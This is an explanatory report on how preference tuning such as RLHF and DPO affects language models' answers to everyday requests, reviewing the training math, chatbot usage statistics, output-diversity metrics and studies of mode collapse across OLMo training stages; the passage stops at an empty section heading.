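# How preference tuning changes language models' answers to ordinary requests

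## What preference tuning is and what people ordinarily ask

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People, or other models used in their place, judge which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

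Preference tuning suits requests where a good answer is easier to recognize than to define. Hardly anyone could write out the rule for a good condolence letter, but most people can choose between two drafts. But if raters lean toward a certain kind of letter, a model trained on their choices may come to write that kind nearly every time. Its answers may also become longer or more uniform in style, or contain more or fewer qualifications. Researchers look for such changes by comparing models before and after tuning, so the details of the tuning matter.

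### From text predictor to chatbot

Lambert uses "How can I improve my sleep quality?" as an example of an everyday question. A *base model*, trained only to predict text, may not answer it. The question could appear in a forum thread, a magazine article or a list of search queries, and the model produces a likely continuation, which might be an answer or more questions about sleep. Lambert shows real outputs for a different prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

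In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers assemble example requests with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. SFT raises the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in the example answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Afterwards the model reliably answers the sleep question. The plain version in Lambert's book is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom.

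In preference tuning, the model learns from comparisons between whole answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it one answer to copy, while a comparison gives it a better and a worse one, so the training also pushes probability away from the worse answer. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, with a smaller gain in ability. The book illustrates the change with a plain and a richer answer about sleep. The richer one has a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a one-line rule and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. The pair does not measure the effect of preference tuning, because the plain answer comes from an early language model, which would differ from a current one in size and training data as well as in tuning.

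Current models usually also go through *verifiable-reward training*, which is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. It differs from preference tuning because no one judges which answer they prefer. No program can check advice about sleep, so this stage would not normally score answers to the sleep question, but it still changes the network that answers it. Differences between a base model and a finished chatbot therefore reflect several kinds of training. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers need to compare the model immediately before and after that stage.

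### Sampling and temperature

When a trained model answers the sleep question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random draw alone, two people who send identical words can get different answers.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%. Another common setting, *top-p*, excludes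 unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to total at least 90% of the probability.

Both settings act after training. They sharpen, flatten or trim the distribution that training produced. Flattening has a practical limit, because at high temperatures the text stops making sense.

### How comparisons become a training signal

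Raters' choices arrive as pairs in which one answer beat another. In RLHF, developers first use the pairs to train a *reward model*, typically a language model refitted to output a single number, the reward r, for a given request and answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, connects these numbers to choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

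If the two rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, A should win about 73% of comparisons, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer to the sleep question would change nothing. The reward model also gives each answer one score, whoever is judging, so disagreement between raters disappears from the training signal. If 73% of raters always favor the structured sleep answer and 27% strongly dislike it, the model learns to score that answer about 1 point higher, just as it would if every rater leaned mildly toward structure and picked it 73% of the time.

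The language model then trains against the reward model. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Since the reward model only approximates the raters, pushing too hard yields answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore add a term that holds the model near its starting point. Averaged over the training requests, the quantity to maximize is:

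expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of answers drawn from the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that model has moved from the starting model, which is normally the model produced by SFT, not the base model. It is the average, over answers drawn from the model in training, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the new model often gives answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given. The weight β sets how much the KL term counts relative to the reward, so a large β keeps the model close to the starting model.

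For any one request this objective has an exact solution. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give it with β standing for the inverse of the penalty weight, so that a large β in their paper means more change. With β as the penalty weight, it reads:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential factor, so the starting model's habits still influence the result, and an answer that had zero probability keeps it whatever its reward. The exponential factor increases with the answer's reward, and more steeply when β is small. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that the results are then divided by their total so that the probabilities sum to one. Because of this division, an answer can become less likely simply because others have higher rewards.

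Depending on β, the same moderate preference among raters can barely change the model or nearly eliminate the plain answer. Suppose the starting model gives the plain sleep answer 80% of the time and the structured one 20%, and the structured answer's reward is higher by 1, which corresponds to raters choosing it 73% of the time. With β at 4, the structured answer's share rises from 20% to 24%. With β at 1 it reaches 40%, and with β at 0.25 it reaches 93%. Real training only approximates this solution, because it uses a limited sample of answers and a network cannot set the probability of each answer independently.

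*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. The trick is to run the formula backwards. If the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward / β), then the reward must equal β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that depends only on the request. Two answers to the same request share that constant, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between them. What remains is a statement about the language model's own probabilities:

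P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(new(A)/old(A)) − log(new(B)/old(B))]))

DPO trains the language model directly on this expression, raising the probability of the winner relative to the loser, each measured against its probability under the starting model. In its basic form, DPO needs no new answers during training, but the model therefore learns only from the pairs in the dataset, which other models may have written, and never gets a score for the answers it would now produce.

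### What people ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers the period from the product's launch to July 2025, found that nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task in 40%, and did neither in the remaining 11%, which included chat, reflection and play.

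The newest figures come from the third version of OpenAI's Signals dataset, released on October 26, 2026, with an automated classification of a million consumer messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its files and reported these shares:

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
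| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Looking things up makes up about another fifth, roughly the same share as writing, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). So advice has overtaken drafting as the typical request, at least in this population. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and leaves out enterprise messages and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use. Some of the fall in technical help may reflect programmers moving to tools it does not cover.

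The new series also does not match the 2025 paper. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that Chatterji and colleagues found the share of non-work messages had passed 70% by mid-2025, whereas it was 67.8% in the revised series for September 2026. The trend within the new series is safer to rely on than any comparison between the two.

Work and private use differ in the kinds of requests people make, as well as in amount. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which estimates that ChatGPT has over a billion users, reports that people at work are more than twice as likely to request a finished product or task as people outside work, where asking remains the largest category. Requests tend to be short. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of real conversations with language models, the median user message is 13 tokens long and the median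 reply is 561. Travel, food and lifestyle each account for 8 to 9% of the dataset's conversations, about the same as business and finance.

These topic counts don't measure how many different answers a request allows. For example, in the sample prompts that OpenAI gives its classifier, the practical guidance category includes both turning off a screensaver, which has one correct procedure, and naming a new coffee shop, for which thousands of names would do.

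In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted requests by whether they allowed one valid response or several. They did this to build Infinity-Chat, a dataset for testing how alike models' answers are. They used the model GPT-4o to classify 37,426 queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classed 26,070 (70%) as open-ended and 8,817 (24%) as closed, and the rest fell into neither group.

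The 70% is the open-ended share of a filtered sample, not of everything people ask. Jiang and colleagues kept only non-toxic, single-turn English queries of 15 to 200 characters, which excludes most requests to edit a pasted document and every follow-up question. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Creative content also makes up 58.0% of Infinity-Chat's open-ended queries, while all writing on consumer ChatGPT, including editing and translation, comes to 21.4%.

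"Open-ended" also covers a wide range of requests. In the open-ended set, 23.6% of queries are labeled as concept explanations (a query can have several labels). An explanation of how black holes work can be worded in many ways, but much of its meaning is fixed, while a poem can vary freely in both wording and meaning.

### Four things "ordinary" can mean

The claim that tuning changes answers to ordinary requests most is hard to test when "ordinary" refers to several properties at once. A request for a birthday card message has all four properties below: people often ask for one, models rarely fail at it, a dull result does little harm, and many different messages would work. A request can also have just one of these properties, as each made-up prompt in the last column does.

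| Property | Meaning | A prompt with only this property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | Many people send requests of this kind | "Is this mole cancer?" |
| Easy | The model almost always gives an acceptable answer | "Our boat is sinking. Which word do we say three times on the radio?" |
| Low-stakes | A poor answer costs little | "What was the dog called in our local furniture shop's 1983 radio advert?" |
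| Open-ended | Many different answers would be acceptable | "Draft a constitution for a country coming out of civil war." |

People often ask chatbots about health worries, but the mole question has one true answer, a photograph may not settle it, and a mistake could be fatal. The distress call ("Mayday") is common knowledge, and few people will ever really need to ask a chatbot for it. The dog's name is unimportant and very hard to find. The constitution could take many defensible forms, but any of them would be hard to write and have serious consequences.

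Of these properties, easiness and open-endedness are the most likely to occur together, because a request with thousands of acceptable answers is easier to answer well. A study that finds large changes on easy requests may therefore be measuring the effect of open-endedness, unless it also includes easy questions with a single answer. The available datasets don't help much in separating the two. OpenAI's figures measure how common a topic is and Infinity-Chat marks whether a query is open-ended, but neither grades requests by difficulty or by the consequences of a bad answer.

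## How output diversity is measured

Researchers can test how many acceptable answers a model gives to an open-ended request by sending the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and comparing the results. The model's *output diversity* is how much those answers differ. *Mode collapse* is when a model concentrates on a few answers even though many others would be acceptable. *Homogenization* is when different models' answers, or different people's writing, become more similar.

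Deciding what counts as a difference is the hard part. Consider three made-up metaphors:

- "Time is a river."
- "Hours flow like water."
- "Time is a thief."

Most readers would say that the first two express the same idea in different words, while the first and third express different ideas in nearly the same words. A measure of wording, however, rates the first two as more different from each other than the first and third.

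### Wording, meaning and logical content

The usual measure of diversity in wording is *distinct-n*, the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a pool of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" each contain three two-word runs and share none, so their distinct-2 is 6/6, the maximum. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share two runs, which leaves four different ones out of six and a distinct-2 of 0.67. The first pair scores higher even though both of its sentences compare time to water, while the second pair uses two different metaphors.

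Distinct-n also falls as the number of answers grows. If a model always answers "Time is a river", its distinct-2 is 0.5 for two answers and 0.02 for fifty. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided it for this reason. For each prompt, they had 50 answers from each model and about three from people, so people would have looked more diverse simply because they gave fewer answers. They instead compared answers two at a time. For each pair, they divided the number of four-character sequences that both answers contain by the number that at least one contains, then averaged over the pairs.

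To compare meaning, researchers use an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Its training gives texts on similar matters vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a similarity score. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For n answers with vectors z₁ to zₙ, the average over all pairs is:

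mean similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

Mean pairwise distance is one minus the average similarity across all pairs of answers. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. Unlike distinct-n, this average does not systematically rise or fall as researchers collect more answers.

Embeddings reflect an answer's topic better than its position. Advice to stop drinking coffee at noon and advice that a cup at four does no harm would probably score as similar, since both are about coffee and sleep. A natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, can detect the conflict. One scoring scheme counts each contradiction as +1, each entailment as −1 and everything else as 0, and averages over pairs. This scheme suits factual and practical answers but is of little use for poems, because two poems about the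 sea will rarely entail or contradict each other, however alike they are.

Embedding scores agree only moderately with human judgments of similarity on open-ended queries. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected three human ratings for each of 90 pairs of answers. The rank correlation between embedding similarity and rated similarity of meaning was 0.417, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave a correlation of 0.606. Even BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, reached 0.538. The correlation between embedding similarity and rated similarity of form, such as length and use of lists, was 0.140 and not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but annotators rated its overall similarity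 2 out of 5.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, got a better result for embeddings. Eleven annotators judged whether a user would find the two answers in each of 105 pairs from GPT-4o meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with the majority verdict at about 0.8, and difference in vocabulary at about 0.65. Meaningful differences may have been easier to detect here, because the tasks ranged from trivia to creative writing and some pairs came from prompts that demanded a different answer.

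On questions with a single correct answer, though, the correlation for embeddings was only 0.43. Two such answers can be worded very differently and still give the same fact. The highest correlations, between 0.90 and 0.94, came from language models that were told what counts as a difference for each task, such as a new plot or setting for a story. Each kind of task had only 15 pairs, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

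### Counting kinds of answer

Another approach is to count the different kinds of answers. NoveltyBench, a benchmark described in *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), does this with a classifier that predicts whether two answers are functionally equivalent, meaning that a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. The classifier was trained on human judgments of 1,000 pairs of answers, out of 1,100 collected. It sorts k answers into groups, and the number of groups is called *distinct_k*. Unlike the similarly named distinct-n, this measure does not count word sequences.

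A count of groups takes no account of how often each kind occurs. Suppose that 100 metaphors about time consist of 80 rivers, 10 thieves and 10 weavers. That makes three kinds, but 64% of people who asked twice would get a river both times. The *effective number* corrects for this. It is the number of equally common answers that would give the same diversity as the observed mix, and the usual formula is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares p:

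effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, the three terms are 0.179, 0.230 and 0.230. They sum to 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9, so the mix is slightly less diverse than an even split between two metaphors, which would give 2. Three equal shares would give 3, and shares of 98, 1 and 1 percent would give about 1.1.

The *Vendi score* extends the effective number to answers that have not been sorted into kinds. It is calculated from a table of the similarity between every pair of answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. Every entry is divided by the number of answers, which makes the table's eigenvalues sum to one, so they can replace the shares in the same formula. If answers of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and answers of different kinds a similarity of 0, the Vendi score for the example is again 1.9. If different kinds have a similarity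 of 0.7, it drops to about 1.4, though the metaphors and their shares are the same. The score is only as reliable as the similarity measure, and 0.7 is a realistic figure for embeddings.

### The Artificial Hivemind result

The best-known measurement on real requests uses mean embedding similarity. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended queries from Infinity-Chat and sampled 50 answers per query from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For the 25 models in their main results, the average similarity among one model's answers to one query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues called this combination of self-repetition and agreement between models the "Artificial Hivemind".

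Their full results cover more than 70 models and are less uniform. The average share of queries above 0.8 is 70%, ranging from 20% for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to 92% for qwen-max. A low figure can also come from incoherent text, which lowers similarity just as real variety does. Davey and colleagues found such text when they read the outputs of some small models in Japanese and Basque.

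Answers should also vary more when a query has more reasonable answers. Jiang and colleagues recruited 86 people to judge how many reasonable answers each of 100 sampled queries had, with three people rating each query. About 35% of the ratings put the number above 20, and 19% put it below three. The average similarity of the models' answers was only slightly lower for queries that at least one rater had marked "more than 20" (0.800) than for the rest (0.837). Either the models' answers vary little more when a query allows more of them, or embedding similarity is too blunt to detect the difference.

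They also measured how much the models' answers overlap. For each query, they pooled all 1,250 answers from the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted the models that had produced them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model's answers clustered separately, and about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer. The models' answers therefore overlap but are far from interchangeable.

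### What to compare a similarity of 0.8 with

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different queries, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. According to a September 2026 reanalysis of answers the team had shared, that baseline is too easy to exceed. It compares, for instance, a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two writers who stick to the topic will produce answers to the same query that are more alike than those.

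The reanalysis instead measured how similar two answers to the *same* query are when they express different ideas. For 50 queries, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the median similarity between answers from different clusters was 0.723. For 15 of the queries, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per query and labeled each with its core idea, without using embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.703. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can therefore score 0.7 just because both are short English metaphors about time.

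The shares of pairs above each threshold show how much of the original finding survives:

| Pairs of answers to the same query | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model's answers, in the original data | 81% | 61% |
| Answers from different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Answers with different ideas, by Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the original figures at ordinary settings are at least as high. One model's answers exceed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as answers with different ideas do. The repetition is therefore real, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggested. Comparing against different-idea answers could also understate the repetition, because those answers all came from language models. If models share habits of phrasing that people lack, the 0.70 to 0.72 includes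 some of the similarity under investigation.

The same issue affects a more recent scale. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models and placed the distance between models on a scale set by the distance D within one model and between random pairs:

N = (D random − D between) / (D random − D within)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. N is 0.905 for embeddings and 0.341 for BLEU, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. But the random pairs mix answers to different prompts, and their embedding distance is 0.895. The distance is 0.101 within one model and 0.176 between models, which is 74% larger. N is still close to 1 because that difference is small compared with 0.895. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N only to rank measures against each other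 and reading it alongside the raw distances.

### One favorite metaphor and a long tail

The reanalysis also re-examined the study's main example, the prompt asking for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and described "two primary clusters", time as a river and time as a weaver. A count of the images doesn't support this. In 2,150 of the original answers, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%. There were 144 different images, or 78 without one model that kept returning lists of ideas. In a new set of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%, and there were again many rarer images.

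The answers are still heavily concentrated, and in one respect this is worse than the paper described, since they have one favorite metaphor instead of two. The tail matters because the rarer metaphors can still be sampled, which an average similarity can't show. Suppose that, in the mix of 80, 10 and 10 percent, two metaphors have a similarity of 0.9 if they share an image and 0.7 if they don't. A random pair shares an image 66% of the time, so the average similarity is 0.83. A model that wrote only about rivers, but varied its wording somewhat more, could have the same average.

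Time was also a favorable example for showing low diversity, since it was among the least diverse of the twelve topics in the reanalysis. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that could be classified, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. In the reanalysis, rewording the prompt also raised measured diversity, which counts against the original conclusion that the remedy must come from training.

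Jiang and colleagues originally called the figure for unrelated answers a baseline, but in a revised version of their paper, posted in October 2026, they call it only a reference for scale. The new description is fair, because the figure helps a reader interpret the numbers but can't establish that 0.8 is more similarity than a varied set of answers would have.

### Comparisons with human answers

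Neither the original study nor the reanalysis had human answers to the same queries, so nobody can tell whether the dominance of the river metaphor is a fault of the models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and people given the same prompt might well do so too. The reanalysis included a small crowdsourced pilot to collect human metaphors, but its results were dropped because most submissions looked AI-written.

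Davey and colleagues have since supplied a human comparison for other prompts. They used OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote, and selected 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most with three or more human answers. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models with openly available weights, using the same embedding model and the same settings as the Hivemind study. The average similarities were:

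| Answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The comparisons in the first and third rows are not quite equal, because they compare one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same chatbot, so a model that varies less than a crowd can narrow what its users see. Comparing different models with different people is a stricter test. The gap is then 0.093, less than half as large, and is in the same direction in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque, which the models handle badly.

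Length could distort the comparison, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in shared character sequences between one model's answers and different people's answers fell only from 0.141 to 0.138. The gap measured with a second embedding model fell from 0.143 to 0.134. This test is crude because it compares the openings of the models' answers with human answers that are mostly complete, but it makes it unlikely that length explains the whole gap.

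In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett also found that models' answers on creativity tests resemble one another more than people's do, even after allowing for differences in how the answers are structured. It seems fairly safe to say that language models vary less than people do on the same open-ended prompt. The size of the gap on everyday requests like those in Infinity-Chat is still unknown, because the volunteers' prompts differ from those queries, so subtracting one study's averages from the other's would mean little.

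### What a sound comparison needs

Both sides of a comparison should answer the same prompts, with the same sampling settings and in a similar format and length. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) has a good design. People and simulated people completed the phrase "It feels like ___" for the same scenarios, and the main measure compared only the metaphors given for the same scenario. This removes most of the similarity that comes from topic and layout. Researchers also need to discard incoherent answers before measuring diversity, and to use a statistic that the number of answers doesn't distort.

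Diversity measures also need a realistic reference point, either human answers or answers known to express different ideas. A single measure is not enough, because different measures can support opposite conclusions. When Qiu and colleagues compared five families of models across releases from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between families fell by 10.0%, which suggests that the families were growing more alike. But the distance measured by sentence matching, which had agreed better with human readers, rose by 9.6%. Most measures also showed each model becoming more repetitive.

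Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show its cause. Every model that Jiang and colleagues tested had already been trained for conversation, so their comparison can't show the effect of that training. The models might agree because they learned from much the same text, because they went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on similar example answers, or because of preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues say that a full causal analysis was beyond their scope, and they plan to test models without instruction training. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing the same model before and after it.

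## Diversity before and after tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of the training stages. Researchers had already seen RLHF reduce output diversity, but mostly in special settings and with simple measures of word overlap. Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter base model. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and for following general instructions they used ready-made models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework. For each task they compared the SFT model with the RLHF model trained from it, so the difference between them comes from preference tuning.

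They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1 and measured diversity in wording, meaning and logical content, each in two ways. *Per-prompt diversity* is the average diversity of the 16 answers to one prompt. *Across-prompt diversity* takes one answer from each of the 500 prompts and measures how much they differ. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt, but a different answer to each prompt, would score very low on the first measure and could score high on the second. A model with low across-prompt diversity answers different requests in much the same way, for instance by starting every letter with the same sentence.

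Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced per-prompt diversity compared with SFT. It reduced across-prompt diversity less, and only on some measures. But the RLHF models performed better than the SFT models on material unlike their training data, such as news articles when they had been trained on Reddit posts. The researchers described this as a trade-off between diversity and generalization.

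The comparison starts after SFT, so it can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. In the instruction task, SFT trained the model to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so the model's answers may have had little variety even before RLHF began.

### Following one model through its stages

Much of the evidence about which stages of training reduce diversity comes from the OLMo models. Their developers are among the few that release checkpoints, the copies of a model saved after each stage.

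*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compares the diversity of stories written by base and tuned versions of five models. The researchers took 53 premises from a Reddit forum where people write stories to each other's prompts, along with 50 human stories per premise, written before language models were widely used. Base models often fail to produce a story, so the researchers gave every model the first 20 tokens of a human story to continue, and sampled 50 continuations per premise. For all five models, the tuned version's stories were less diverse in both wording and meaning.

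For two of the five models, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, they also measured diversity after each training stage. Per-prompt diversity declined at every stage except the last, verifiable-reward training, which had little effect. The steepest drop was in *recall*, at the DPO stage. To compute recall, an embedding model turns each story into a point. The balls around the language model's stories, each reaching to that story's third-nearest neighbor, together make up the region the model covers. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside this region. *Precision* is the share of the model's stories that fall inside the region covered by human ones.

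DPO seems to have confined the models' stories to a smaller part of the range that human stories cover. A shift toward a polished style that Reddit's amateur writers seldom use could also lower recall, because fewer human stories would fall within the model's range, however varied its own stories were. But that shift should also lower precision, and tuned models had higher precision than base models.

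### Three lines of training from one base model

The most detailed study is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that include summaries, code, maths, general instructions, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. All the checkpoints descend from one base model, along three lines:

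- The *Think* line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and verifiable-reward training followed.
- The *Instruct* line answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by the same two further stages.
- The *RL-Zero* line skips SFT and DPO. Its six versions each went through reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mix.

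Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring anything, so their results concern only final answers. Their main measure of diversity in meaning is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
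| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, because its SFT started from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model. The first round lowered diversity by 62 points, and the second, which used a broader set of examples, raised it by 24. Training on example answers evidently doesn't always narrow a model. The result doesn't show what the broader set would have done to the base model directly, because no checkpoint was trained that way.

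DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that were left in the Instruct line (37%) and 4 of the 38 left in the Think line (11%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to each model's state before DPO, since a model that has already narrowed has less diversity to lose. However, the two lines also used different preference pairs. The Instruct set was larger (about 260,000 pairs against 200,000) and included pairs judged by a GPT model, so the data may explain some of the gap.

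The averages cover 15 tasks, and the results vary widely between them. DPO lowered the diversity of the Instruct line's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by 53 points, but lowered diversity by only 2 points on WildBench, a set of demanding requests from real users. On grade-school maths problems, DPO raised diversity by 21 points, and the reinforcement learning stage then lowered it by 37.

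Alpaca, a collection of short general instructions, is the task closest to ordinary requests. On it, the Think line lost 56 points at SFT and 7 at DPO, then regained 9 in the final stage, ending with 46% of the base model's diversity. The Instruct line lost 47, 15 and 2 points at the same stages and ended with 35%. Most of the loss in both lines therefore came before preference tuning, though DPO still removed more than a quarter of the diversity that the Instruct line had left after SFT.

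Despite RL-Zero's average of 93%, three of the six versions lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's diversity in meaning on Alpaca. None of them had been through SFT or DPO, so reinforcement learning with other kinds of reward can also narrow answers to general instructions.

The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, which might itself make their answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer at once. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the trained network and not in the format. Their results for Alpaca fit this conclusion, since the average distance between the final Think model's answers rose only from 0.146 to 0.161, compared with 0.319 for the base model. But their results for summaries don't. For Reddit posts the distance doubled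 from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and for CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse. A judge model preferred the Think model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning but only 50% without it, so some of the regained diversity probably comes from bad summaries.

### Answers that no longer depend on the wording

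A base model's answers also vary with small changes in the lead-in to a question. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) set out to explain the mode collapse that Yang and Holtzman and others had noted in 2025. They used 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a random digit, each with a known list of possible answers. For each task they wrote 100 lead-ins, from a playful "drum roll" to a formal "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 usable answers to each lead-in. They did this for every stage of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3.

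In the base models, the most common answer depended on the lead-in. For example, one lead-in made 7 the most common digit, and another made it 1. After SFT, the models gave nearly the same mix of answers whatever the lead-in. For each task, Samanta and colleagues then looked for the lead-in whose mix in the base model best matched the mix after SFT, and usually found a close match. They infer that SFT selects one of the base model's existing mixes and applies it to every lead-in. This inference is weaker than the finding that the lead-ins stop mattering, because a search through 100 candidates will often find a close match.

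DPO and the final stage concentrated the answers further. Samanta and colleagues took the most common answers in the best-matching base distribution, enough to make up at least 90% of it. By the end of training, the share of answers in that set was about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and about 28% higher for Tülu 3. One task, picking a number from 1 to 500, went against the pattern. In two tasks with no fixed list of answers, naming a color and giving a one-word metaphor for time, the later stages again concentrated the answers on those already common after SFT.

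This suggests that, at least for short answers, SFT makes the model respond similarly to different phrasings, while preference tuning and the training after it make its most common answers even more common. Rewording the prompt may still increase diversity in longer answers, as it did in the reanalysis of the Hivemind data.

### Whether tuning mainly removes bad answers

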